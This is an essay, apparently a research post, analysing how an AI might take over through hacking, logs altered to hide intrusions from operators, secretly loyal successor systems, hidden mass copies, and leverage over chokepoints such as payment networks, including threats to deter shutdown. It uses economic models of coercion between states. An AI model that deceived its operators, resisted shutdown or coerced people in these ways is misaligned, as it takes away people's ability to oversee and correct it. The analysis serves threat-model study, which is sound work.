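An AI could also take control of a system that nobody meant to give it. It might exploit a software flaw, steal an engineer's credentials, or alter the logs so that its operators saw nothing wrong. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that is better at hacking than any human expert. Such systems might seize the robots and autonomous weapons that a country's armed forces already use. A fraction of those forces might be enough, since coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions.

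Intrusion requires almost no share of output, because somebody else has built the system and paid for it, but the system must be worth breaking into. A hacker can do far more with a fleet of drones that obeys whoever has the right codes than with an army whose soldiers take orders from an officer they know. The opportunity grows as people automate critical systems, with or without AI. Payment networks and power grids already depend on ordinary software, so an AI would not have to wait for other AI systems to run them.

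An AI that breaks into a system is also more likely to lose control of it than one that people chose to trust with it. Once the owners notice the intrusion, they can disconnect machines, change credentials and restore backups. An AI that they had put in charge could keep running the system for years without giving them a reason to investigate.

### Control through people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize a country. AI that replaced a country's soldiers and officials could be loyal to one person, openly or in secret. The head of an AI company might tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until the armed forces were using secretly loyal systems. Researchers have built small demonstrations of AI that hides its aims until it can act on them.

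Davidson and colleagues think that most of this carries over to AI with aims of its own. An AI designing its successors could make them loyal to itself instead of to the head of the company. A human plotter might even make the AI's task easier. In an online discussion of their work, one participant points out that most people would oppose the plot, so its leader could not ask them to monitor the AI systems and would have to trust those systems. If they did not share his aims, they could take power for themselves, or leave him in office, perhaps still believing he was in charge, for as long as other governments preferred to deal with a human.

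The same participant draws a more reassuring conclusion from a coup that works as planned. If AI systems can take over a country and then hand it to the person who gave the order, they are probably doing what people tell them. Another participant doubts this, because an AI that still found its human leader useful would behave the same way.

Advising leaders is the way to gain control that depends least on AI's share of output. The offices of a president and a few generals produce almost none of a country's GDP, and an AI adviser could have great influence there while everyone else worked as before. But that influence lasts only as long as the leaders listen. They may have other advisers, human or AI, who disagree, and an AI caught lying to them could quickly lose its position.

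### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being far cleverer than any person. He thinks systems with roughly human abilities could do it if there were enough of them and they worked together.

His numbers come from the difference between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers for more copies.

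The AIs would also need to run somewhere people couldn't shut them down. Karnofsky suggests they might recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them, or deceive the company that ran them about what its computers were doing. From there they could develop weapons until people hesitated to attack them.

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies no longer looks far-fetched. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. But that estimate covers everyone's chips, whereas Karnofsky's copies would all belong to one developer. The agents are also not human-level in his sense. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives its own count of 7 million with the caveat that people can do many tasks that current AI can't, however much computing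 power it has.

More copies may not mean proportionally more power, either. Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist replying to Karnofsky doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who turned up within about a year. But the writer finds an AI takeover plausible and doesn't think it depends on such large numbers.

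In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create these AIs for profit and use them throughout the economy. Together, the AIs could end up with an economy at least as large as the human one. Someone who holds the output view could agree with nearly all of this.

He also considers a world in which people let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available computing power. In that world, a single AI might break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and begin to make money, while looking from outside like a small trading firm. It would start with almost no share of economic output, and the critical system would be the world's stock of computers.

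A population of digital workers would find it harder to stay hidden as it grew. If 7 million of them would fill all of OpenAI's computers, a hidden population of one million would need about a seventh of OpenAI's computing power, and it could hardly rent that much without anyone asking who the customer was. But if the computing power needed for the same work fell by a factor of 13 a year, as fast as Epoch AI estimates the price of that work falls, the same million would need only a thirteenth as much a year later, which would make them easier to hide.

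## How bargaining power can differ from share of output

An AI that controlled a payment network, or something else people rely on, could demand concessions by threatening to stop the service. Economists have studied a similar case, asking how much powerful countries can extract from weaker ones by threatening to stop selling to them. In their model, a supplier's leverage depends on how badly buyers would manage without it, which can be very different from how much it produces.

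### What a target gains by giving in

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models coercion as a game in three steps. First, each government sets policies for its own firms, such as subsidies for domestic alternatives to imports. A dominant country then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet a demand, or lose everything it buys from that country and its partners. Finally, the firms produce, using all their usual inputs if they accepted and whatever they can still get if they refused.

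The cost of refusal limits what the dominant country can demand. In the model, this cost is V − V°, where V is the firm's profit if it keeps access and V° is its profit if it loses access. If the firm would earn $100 million with access and $70 million without it, the limit is $30 million. The limit would rise to $50 million if the supplier's product improved enough for the firm to earn $120 million with access, or if the product stayed the same but the firm's alternatives worsened until it could earn only $50 million without access.

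For a society that uses AI, it matters a great deal whether it can still go back to its old methods. Suppose a firm earned $70 million before it used AI. As long as it can return to its old methods, an AI can demand no more than the gains it brought. But if everyone who knew those methods has left and the firm would now earn only $50 million without AI, giving in to the AI's demands could leave it earning less than the original $70 million.

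Clayton and colleagues build this kind of deterioration into their model. A payment system is more useful the more people use it, so every customer who moves to the dominant system makes the alternatives a little worse. Each firm ignores this because it is too small to have much effect, but the dominant country takes it into account and pushes firms to use its system more than would be best for the world as a whole.

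Governments can anticipate this, and in the simplest version of the model they stop their firms from using the foreign system at all, which leaves the dominant country with no power. The dominant country does better if it can commit to taking only a small part of the gap, because other countries then keep using its system. An AI might benefit from similar restraint if years without demands encouraged people to depend on it.

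Threats are also more effective in combination. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), the dominant country's power comes from linking separate relationships, so that a firm that defies it over one loses them all. A firm might accept losing a software supplier in a dispute, but give in if it would lose its bank as well. This favours an AI that works in many sectors, if it can coordinate its actions across them.

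### The exact measure

Clayton and colleagues measure power as log V − log V°, the proportional loss of profit from refusing. The formula they apply to trade data, in simpler letters than theirs, is

Power = b/(1 − b) × Σ e × 1/(1 − h) × log[1 − f + f(1 − w)^((h − 1)/(s − 1))]

The sign Σ means that they work out everything after it for each sector and add up the results. They use two sectors, finance and everything else. The letters have these meanings:

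- w is the fraction of the target's foreign purchases in a sector that the dominant country controls. It can include what the country's allies sell, if they would join in the threat.
- s is the elasticity of substitution between the products of different foreign countries.
- f is the fraction of the target's spending in the sector that goes abroad.
- h is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign products.
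- e is the sector's share of the target's spending on inputs.
- b is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of every input.

Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods and most services, but at 1.78 for finance, where substitutes are much harder to find. They set h at half of s, because home products tend to be worse substitutes for foreign ones than foreign products are for each other. They set b at 0.8, so b/(1 − b) equals 4 and profits are very sensitive to costs. If losing a supplier raised a firm's costs by 6%, its profit would fall by about a fifth. The loss to a country would be smaller, since profits make up only part of its income.

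### A broad share against a narrow one

The main features of the measure are easier to see if the target has no home-made alternative and buys everything in a sector from outside suppliers. The question is then how much the sector's price rises when one supplier withdraws. "Price" here means the lowest cost of getting a given amount of useful input from whoever still sells it. In this type of model, the price P satisfies

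P^(1 − s) = Σ a × p^(1 − s)

where p is what one supplier charges, a reflects how useful buyers find its product, and Σ adds up all the suppliers. Each supplier's share of the sector's sales is the same as its share of this sum. If a supplier with share w withdraws, a fraction 1 − w of the sum remains, so the price becomes

P × (1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The formula works only when s is above 1. As s falls towards 1, even a small supplier becomes indispensable. At s = 1.1, losing a supplier with 10% of a sector would nearly triple the price.

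Suppose s is 2 and an AI supplies 30% of every sector. If the AI withdraws, every sector's price rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, so buyers' total costs rise by 43%.

An AI might instead supply 95% of a single sector, which takes 2% of spending, and nothing else. If this AI withdraws, the sector's price rises by a factor of 1/0.05 = 20. The effect on total costs depends on whether other sectors can replace this one. If they can't, buyers need as much of it as before, so the $2 they spent on it out of every $100 becomes $40, and their total bill rises 38%, to $138.

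But buyers might be able to use a twentieth as much of the sector's product and more of other things. If each sector's share of spending stays fixed, the cost of producing the same output rises by a factor of 20^0.02, or only 6%.

The table gives the rise in total costs for these cases, and for a higher value of s.

| What the AI supplies | s = 2, other sectors can't replace this one | s = 2, spending shares stay fixed | s = 6, other sectors can't replace this one | s = 6, spending shares stay fixed |
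|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of every sector | 43% | 43% | 7% | 7% |
| 95% of a sector that takes 2% of spending | 38% | 6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 85% of a sector that takes 2% of spending | 11% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The example doesn't support either the output view or the chokepoint view by itself, because the comparison depends on how easily people could replace each AI. When both AIs have the same s, the first, with its broad share, has more leverage in every column, although the gap can be as small as 43% to 38% even though the second earns less than a fifteenth as much. But the two need not have the same s. If the first AI does office work that plenty of other software could do, its s might be 6 and its leverage 7%. If the second runs a payment network with an s of 2, its leverage is 38% or 6%, depending on whether anything else can do the job of payments.

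An AI that supplied 60% of every sector could still raise costs by 150% if s were 2, and by 20% even if s were 6, so the output view is right that such an AI would be hard to refuse unless it were very easy to replace. The comparison undermines only the claim that an AI with a small share must be easy to refuse.

### The last few per cent of control

If other sectors can't replace the one the narrow AI controls, reducing its control from 95% to 85% cuts its leverage from 38% to 11%. The AI loses only about a tenth of its sales, but the part of the sector that people can fall back on triples, from 5% to 15%. The AI's withdrawal would multiply the sector's price by 20 at 95% control and by 100 at 99% control.

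In finance, Clayton and colleagues think a rival provider with a tenth of the market would be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to resist much of the dominant supplier's pressure. The rival gains much less power than the dominant supplier loses. With s = 2, a supplier that falls from 90% of a sector to 80% can multiply the price by 5 instead of 10. If a single rival takes all of that business and grows from 10% to 20%, it can raise the price by at most 25%, up from 11%.

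*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) advises governments to diversify at true chokepoints and leave most trade alone. The equivalent for AI would be to have people or independent software handle perhaps 15% of a critical service, even if this cost more. This protection would probably cost more than the paper's economic model suggests. Each buyer in the model is too small to affect prices, so it can move all its business to the alternative. A whole country could not move its payments overnight to a network designed for 15% of the traffic.

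The alternative also has to be independent. Suppose five AI systems each supply 19% of a sector, with s = 2. If one withdraws, the sector's price rises by 23%. If all five withdraw together, the sector loses 95% of its supply and the price rises twentyfold. Competition between five companies that owned the systems would not prevent this if the systems were copies of one model and acted together.

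### Why sales are a poor guide to large losses

A well-known theorem supports the view that 2% of an economy could not matter very much. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten showed that in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales relative to GDP. If a sector's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, output falls by 0.04%. This is because firms buy an input until the last unit is worth only its price. The price therefore measures the value lost when one unit is lost, so the effect on output can be calculated without knowing which industries depend on which.

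Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* why an industry's sales relative to GDP are a poor guide to the harm from a large loss of its output. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so by Hulten's theorem a tiny shock to either would hurt the economy equally. A large loss of electricity would do more harm than the theorem implies, because the price of electricity reflects only the value of the last unit, and the first units are worth far more. When something hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so it takes up a growing share of spending and each further loss does more damage than the one before. Hulten's theorem stays exact for large shocks only if spending shares never change.

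The simplest version of their model makes this concrete. Suppose that workers can't move between industries, and that the elasticity of substitution between one good and all the others is 0.5. If the good normally takes 4% of spending, then

Y = 1/(0.96 + 0.04/A)

where A is the fraction of the good's usual supply that remains and Y is total output compared with normal. Losing 1% of the good reduces output by 0.04%, just as Hulten's theorem predicts. Losing half of it reduces output by 3.8%, almost twice what simple proportion would suggest. Losing 95% reduces output by 43%, whereas multiplying 95% by the good's 4% share would give less than 4%.

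Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with 0.23% by Hulten's rule. In their simulations, a large negative shock to the American oil and gas industry does considerably more damage than one to retail trade, which has similar sales, because nearly every industry uses oil and gas and it is hard to increase their production by moving resources from elsewhere.

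The studies that Baqaee and Farhi draw on find that the elasticity of substitution between different kinds of input is well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, over periods of up to a few years. For the AI that supplies 95% of one sector, the rise in costs would be 6% if the elasticity between that sector and the others were 1, 14% if it were 0.5, and 38% if it were zero. Clayton and colleagues assume fixed spending shares in their main estimates, which implies an elasticity of 1, so their figures may understate how much power a chokepoint brings.

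For individual firms, by contrast, sales usually overstate the damage a failure would do, because customers can often switch to another firm in the same industry. But this depends on what the firm supplies. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) compares firm failures under different assumptions about substitution and finds that sales are a rough guide to the damage when customers can replace one input with another. When production needs inputs in fixed proportions, the damage depends on how many other firms rely on the failed one, directly or through their suppliers, and no simple measure such as sales predicts it. One AI company among several might therefore have less leverage than its revenue suggests, while AI systems that together made up a whole critical sector could have much more.

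The cost of a shortage also depends on how much time the economy has had to adjust. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares the short-run and long-run costs. A carmaker that runs out of a cheap chip can't use extra workers or steel instead, so at first the shortage costs the full value of the finished products that can't be made without it. Later, other suppliers expand, and the cost falls to the extra expense of making chips. In the paper's example, a 5% loss in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits costs about $250 billion in the short run, because the circuits go into final goods worth $5 trillion, and about $25 billion in the long run.

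The economist Larry Summers imagined colleagues explaining after a huge power failure that electricity was only 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it could not have cost more than 3% of output.

The elasticity of substitution for a payment network or a power grid rises as people find alternatives. Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that inputs which firms can't swap over three months become weak substitutes within a year. Clayton and colleagues model an intermediate period, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but nobody has had time to build a new financial system. An AI that threatened to stop all payments tomorrow could have more leverage than their formula gives, but it would lose some of that leverage every week that people held out.

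### How an AI differs from a dominant country

In the model, the dominant country can legally order its firms to stop selling their products, and they obey. An AI has no legal right to withhold its work. If it refused to work, its owner could order it to resume, retrain it or replace it, and the courts would support the owner.

For an AI, w should include only the supply it could withhold, which excludes any system it operates but its owner could quickly hand to a replacement. The model fits an AI company much better because the company could lawfully threaten to switch off its service, though the leverage would then belong to the company, not the AI.

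The model also requires the target to believe the threat. Clayton and colleagues can easily assume this because each target is a single small firm, and the dominant country loses almost nothing by punishing it. An AI that stopped a whole society's payments might also harm itself. Elliott and Jackson account for such harm by dividing the target's percentage loss by the threatening country's percentage loss. In one of their examples, a country that withholds a component loses a seventieth of its GDP while the target loses a tenth, so the threatening country's power is 7 by this measure.

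They find that a country is strongest when it can disrupt a small industry at home and cause large effects abroad, few of which come back to it. A payment network produces little itself, and everyone needs it, including power companies and chip makers, so an AI that stopped payments could soon be short of electricity and spare parts.

People can also make threats. In Clayton and colleagues' model, only the dominant country can do so, but Elliott and Jackson show that two countries can each have substantial power over the other through different goods. People have this kind of power over an AI as long as they supply its electricity, and they could use that power to resist its demands long before the AI produced most of the economy's output.

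Even a correct figure for a society's loss might not predict what the AI could get. The political economist Jeffry Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, a response to this line of research, points out that a threat has to affect whoever can grant the concession. If a country's army is blocking the concession, sanctions may achieve nothing unless they hurt the army or weaken its influence. An AI that could ruin a few ministers might therefore get more out of a government than one that could raise everyone's costs by 6%. Frieden also notes that pressure can lead the target to invent substitutes, so that refusing again would hurt it less.

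He also doubts that anyone can know how much a government values what it might have to give up. An AI would face the same problem and could easily demand too much.

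## What economic coercion between states shows

Governments have cut one another off from goods, money and shipping routes often enough to test whether controlling a small but critical part of an economy brings power. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that threats to cut a country off work only at true chokepoints, which meet three conditions: one country or a group of close allies has a near monopoly, the target can't find a substitute in the short term, and the cutoff hurts the target far more than the country imposing it.

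Fishman uses "near monopoly" to mean close to 90% of a market. Nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar, the American company Nvidia sells more than 85% of AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. These figures fit the theory that power rises steeply near full control. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from Qualcomm's chips and other inputs, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It survived only because Xi Jinping personally asked Donald Trump for a reprieve.

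### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In 2024 China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting the metals and magnets, or around 0.02% of its GDP.

In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs with strict controls on rare earth exports. Within weeks Ford temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon was searching for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States agreed to scale back the tariffs if China suspended the controls. A few months later the United States tightened its own export controls, and China announced a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing its rare earths. The United States then withdrew the new rules and began to relax its limits on selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

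Fishman attributes China's success to the damage it could do. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey (USGS) that losing 30% of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. But *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, a report from the think tank CSIS, gives almost the same figures, 2.1% and $602 billion, for a 30% loss of gallium, which isn't a rare earth. Both estimates probably come from the model in *A model to assess industry vulnerability to disruptions in mineral commodity supplies* (Manley, Alonso and Nassar 2022), which covered 56 minerals and used data from 2012.

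The Geological Survey itself later found serious faults in that model. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) explains that the model treated everything an industry made as if it contained the mineral. In the model, a gallium shortage therefore held back the whole chip industry, although only some chips contain gallium. The model also ignored prices, and its results depended heavily on a largely arbitrary assumption about how far demand for each industry's products could fall. With a new model, the Survey estimated that losing all of China's gallium would cost the United States $3.1 billion.

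Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) have since applied a refined version to 84 minerals in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*. They separate the part of each industry that uses the mineral from the part that doesn't, and account for higher prices and spare capacity in other countries. They estimate that a full year without Chinese supplies would cost $383 million for neodymium, $1.4 billion for gallium and $4.5 billion for samarium, another rare earth. Their figures for the six rare earths they list as under Chinese restrictions add up to about $11 billion, or 0.04% of American GDP.

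China's power, measured by Elliott and Jackson's ratio of percentage losses, is about 2 on the newer figures, even if China gave up all its rare-earth exports. It would be more than 100 on Fishman's figures.

The newer figures may be too low. Nassar and colleagues consider one mineral at a time, but China restricted several at once, which could cut off the metals that manufacturers might otherwise use as substitutes. They also assume that suppliers outside China could send their output to the United States. Bogmans and Gomez-Gonzalez, writing for the International Monetary Fund, think rare-earth shortages could cause sizable GDP losses in importing countries. Still, the loss would have to be fifty times the $11 billion estimate to reach 2% of GDP.

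So Washington probably gave way because of who suffered rather than the total damage. A closed car factory and a threatened missile programme get a government's attention quickly, which supports Frieden's point that a threat has to affect whoever can grant the concession. The first concession was also easy to make, because the tariffs were costing Americans money too, and a government will meet a small demand even if refusing would do it only a little harm. Relaxing chip controls was a larger concession, but some American officials already wanted to sell China more chips so that it would depend on American chips, and China's threat may have settled an existing argument in Washington.

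The largest loss Nassar and colleagues estimate is from a year without South African rhodium, which would cost the United States $64 billion, nearly six times as much as the six restricted rare earths combined. Yet they put the chance of South Africa cutting off the supply at only about 4%, based on machine-learning models trained on factors such as countries' past trade restrictions and how far they dominate world exports.

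### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran produces well under 1% of the world's output, but its coast runs along the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran closed the strait. Fishman describes how it hit a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Shipping companies then stopped carrying other Gulf states' oil through the strait, while tankers carrying Iranian oil kept passing through. Analysts had assumed that Iran wouldn't dare close the strait, because they thought this would take scores of sea mines and block Iran's own exports.

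The Hormuz closure stopped more than 14 million barrels a day of oil production, the largest supply disruption in history, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate in AOG Digital's *IEA Expects Gradual Hormuz Recovery, Oversupplied Market in 2027* (2026). Bogmans and Gomez-Gonzalez report that oil cost nearly $106 a barrel in March, 58% more than in August 2025. According to Argus Media's *IEA sees greater oil demand fall in 2026* (2026), world oil demand in the second quarter was 4.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. That is a fall of roughly 5%, so stocks and other producers must have made up much of the missing oil.

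Iran soon gained from the closure, because in March the United States lifted sanctions on some 140 million barrels of Iranian oil in the hope of lowering prices. The oil was worth nearly $15 billion at that month's price, though Iran may have received less. Fishman also thinks the closure forced Washington to change its war aims. In June the two countries agreed that Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the naval blockade it had imposed on Iran in April. Oil was back at its pre-war price by 25 June, according to The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026).

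The agreement broke down in July, when fighting resumed and the United States brought back the blockade. By August Iran was asking for much more. It wanted compensation and an end to sanctions and military threats before it would reopen the strait, MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026) reports. Trump replied that the United States was only "semi-negotiating" and was watching Iran run out of money.

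Washington seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the Strait of Hormuz in the hope that Iran would eventually give way on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). The strait was still shut at the end of August (Fortune, *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut*, 2026). By 19 November Iran and Oman had agreed in outline on shipping routes, but Hilotin's *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'* (2026) found no evidence that a permanent agreement had taken effect.

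Fishman published his article before most of this happened, and later events make Iran's position look weaker than he suggested. His third condition held in March, when Iran could stop its neighbours' oil and still sell its own. The blockade targeted that advantage. The United States couldn't quickly replace the strait, but it could make the closure more expensive for Iran.

Fishman also overstates the case when he writes that there are no alternative routes. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines to ports outside the strait, with 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day of spare capacity before the war, according to the IEA's *Strait of Hormuz Factsheet* (2026). The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, reports in *Alternative routes have helped keep some Middle East crude oil exports moving* that loadings at two such ports more than doubled, to about 5.8 million barrels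 a day. The extra oil replaced perhaps a fifth of the crude that used to pass through Hormuz, which still left a very large shortage.

The effect of the closure is hard to separate from the effect of the war, because Iran was also firing missiles and the United States had other reasons to want the fighting to end. But at least the smaller concessions, such as lifting oil sanctions in March, were plainly a response to the price of oil.

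### Pressure that failed

In April 2025 Trump predicted that other countries would give in to American tariffs because the United States had the biggest market in the world. The United States is the largest importer, but it buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so a typical country shut out of the American market could still sell to the countries that buy the rest. Exports from Brazil and China to the United States fell sharply that year, but both countries sold enough elsewhere to set annual records for total exports.

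Trump wrongly inferred leverage from size. His case shows that the largest participant in a market may have little power if there are many others. It doesn't refute the output view, because 13% is far short of a majority.

Canada had no such alternatives. It sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and can't quickly redirect its pipelines, so Fishman's first two conditions more or less held. The third did not, because American refineries and power grids need Canadian energy. The economist David Henderson estimated that a 25% tariff would cost about $700 per American household. The Trump administration exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff Canada actually faced was 3.1%, the lowest of any major American trading partner.

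The mask shortage of 2020 is an example of the second condition failing. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American factories met less than a tenth of demand. China then kept more masks for its own people, and American shops ran out. By the summer, masks were plentiful enough for state and local governments to require people to wear them. Within a year American factories were making four times as many N95 masks. China had not been trying to coerce anyone, but if it had, it would have had only a few months to do so.

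Western sanctions on Russia failed for different reasons. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite a US warning of "swift and severe consequences". Since earlier Western sanctions in 2014, it had prepared by building domestic payment systems and connecting to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues think helped to weaken the effect of the 2022 sanctions. The demand was also very large, and a government that has decided to conquer its neighbour may accept heavy losses before it gives up.

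The sanctions could also have been more severe. President Biden avoided aggressive measures against Russian oil, although polls suggested that most Americans would pay more for fuel to punish Russia. In March 2026, after Iran closed the strait, the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russian oil to lower prices and got no concessions on Ukraine in return. So this case is better evidence of how much economic pain Western governments would accept than of how much Russia would have accepted.

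Russia also had leverage through natural gas, since it supplied a little over half of Germany's before the war. In March 2022, *What if?*, a paper by the economist Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues, forecast that German output would fall by between 0.5% and 3% if the country suddenly stopped importing Russian energy. Some industrial leaders expected the worst crisis since the Second World War. The forecast used a model that Baqaee had developed with Farhi.

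Russia reduced its deliveries that summer and shut its main pipeline to Germany around the end of August. Germany bought more gas from other countries, opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December, and persuaded households and factories to use less. It got through the winter without rationing gas. The economy roughly stagnated, and Germany kept supporting Ukraine.

Bachmann and his colleagues were much closer to the truth than the industrial leaders, but events didn't test their forecast exactly. They had assumed a sudden stop in the spring, but Germany had several more months to fill its storage. The winter was also mild, and the government spent heavily to protect people from high prices. A complete stop in March might have cost more. Still, the outcome suggests that even a country that relied on one supplier for half its gas could find substitutes faster than most people in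 the industry believed.

### How use wears a chokepoint out

Whenever a country exploits a chokepoint, its targets have a reason to build alternatives. Fishman advises against raising the pressure gradually, because targets begin to adapt after the first step and each later step achieves less. Adaptation in Russia, for example, includes a university master's degree in evading sanctions.

Replacement times vary enormously.

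| What the target had to replace | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Chinese masks | Enough for general use within about six months |
| Russian gas in Germany | Less than a year, at a high price |
| The Strait of Hormuz | About a fifth of the crude oil within three months, through existing pipelines |
| Chinese rare earths | Estimates run from two years to more than a decade |
| Western payment systems, for Russia | Eight years of preparation softened the sanctions of 2022 but didn't cancel them |
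| The dollar payment system, for China | A limited fallback after eleven years, and no rival yet |

The quick replacements mostly involved simple products or equipment that already existed, while replacing China's rare earths requires new mines, refineries and magnet factories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes to break China's hold in two years, but Fishman notes that a typical mine takes nine years to begin production. Econofact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* estimates that building American processing would take a decade or more. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, refining and magnet production are the stages that most need new capacity.

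Payment systems are slow to replace because a new one has few users. China launched its own, CIPS, in 2015, after seeing what the United States had done to Russia. About 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part, but CIPS is still much smaller than SWIFT, the main international network for payment messages. Fishman thinks China wants CIPS mainly as insurance, and that it could already settle a meaningful volume of payments in Chinese currency if the United States cut China off from the dollar. Even a small alternative can help a great deal if it can expand quickly in a crisis.

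China reacted to the 2014 threat even though it wasn't the target, so threatening to use a chokepoint can weaken it even among countries that are only watching. Fear of a threat can have the same effect. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle hold more than 70% of the world cloud computing market, and European governments have begun paying for alternatives although Washington has never used that dominance against them.

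Using a chokepoint doesn't always weaken it, since users may stay with a system they distrust if every alternative carries the same risk. In the three years after Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves, the dollar's share of international payments rose at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen. The governments that issue those currencies had joined the freeze, so moving to them would have offered no protection.

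### What stood behind the threats

The rare-earth controls and the closure of Hormuz show that controlling something that makes up a small share of output can bring real bargaining power. China and Iran each got the United States, the world's largest economy, to change its policy. But they won specific concessions, such as lower tariffs or the release of some oil from sanctions, and neither came close to governing the country.

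Neither asked to, so the cases can't prove that no chokepoint could bring that much. The Hormuz case suggests, though, that the same chokepoint achieves less as the demands grow. Iran got sanctions relief on some of its oil within weeks, but in August it was still waiting for compensation and a general end to sanctions. The United States would have given up far more by granting those demands.

Both countries also had resources beyond the chokepoint itself to back their threats. The $3.4 billion China earned from rare earths was a tiny part of the world's second-largest economy, which could absorb American tariffs while China waited. China's refineries are on its own territory, and no American government could seize them without risking a nuclear war. Iran had missiles, drones and a long coast, and the US Navy and Air Force had not restored normal traffic after six months. An AI that controlled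 a critical system just as firmly would start without an army or territory, and its machines would usually be in buildings owned by the people it was threatening.

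## The difference between disrupting a society and ruling it

An AI that can stop a payment network can do enormous harm, but a ruler needs people to do things, such as generate electricity, collect taxes and guard buildings. Schelling illustrates the difference with an arrest. A policeman can knock a man out, but then somebody has to carry him to jail. If the policeman instead twists the man's arm, and eases the pain whenever the man walks, the man will walk to jail himself.

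Threats have sometimes won a great deal with little violence. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged because the fear of German violence made the Danes submit. In 1847 an American army spared Mexico City in return for everything the United States wanted from the war. But both armies were already present and could have used force if the threats had failed, which an AI without an army could not do.

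### Preventing and compelling

Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from doing something, from compellence, which makes someone do something. An AI that warned people not to shut it down would be attempting deterrence, while one that demanded a chip factory would be attempting compellence.

An AI's demand to be left alone is clear, but an order to cooperate leaves open how much cooperation is enough. Governing consists largely of open-ended orders like that. A demand for action also needs a deadline that gives people enough time to comply but not enough to build a substitute for what the AI controls.

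A side can deter others by threatening something that would be disastrous for itself, because a deterrent threat that works never has to be carried out. To compel, it usually has to begin the harm and keep it up until the other side gives in, so it must be able to bear the consequences. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them, and the captive knows it. An AI that threatened to kill the engineers who kept its power stations running would have the same problem, because it would need them alive.

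It is also harder to convince people that giving in will end the matter. An army that retreats a mile on demand can't be sure it won't be ordered to retreat another. Deterrence has less of this problem, because each day that the threat isn't carried out shows that the threatener is keeping its side of the bargain. An AI would find it particularly hard to reassure people. Even if it had served reliably for years, the threat itself would show them that they had misjudged it. They also couldn't easily check whether it had kept hidden access to a network it had promised to give up.

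Control of a payment network is therefore probably better suited to protecting an AI from shutdown than to making people obey it.

### A threat that would hurt the AI too

Suppose an AI that controls the payment network makes a demand that would leave people 10 worse off and the AI 10 better off. If the network stopped until people had built another, they would lose 30. The AI would lose 40, because it depends on power companies and repair firms that would no longer receive any money. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. Each cell of the table gives people's gain or loss first and the AI's second, compared with what each would have if the AI had demanded nothing.

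| | The AI stops payments if people refuse | The AI backs down if people refuse |
|---|---|---|
| People comply | −10, +10 | −10, +10 |
| People refuse | −30, −40 | 0, 0 |

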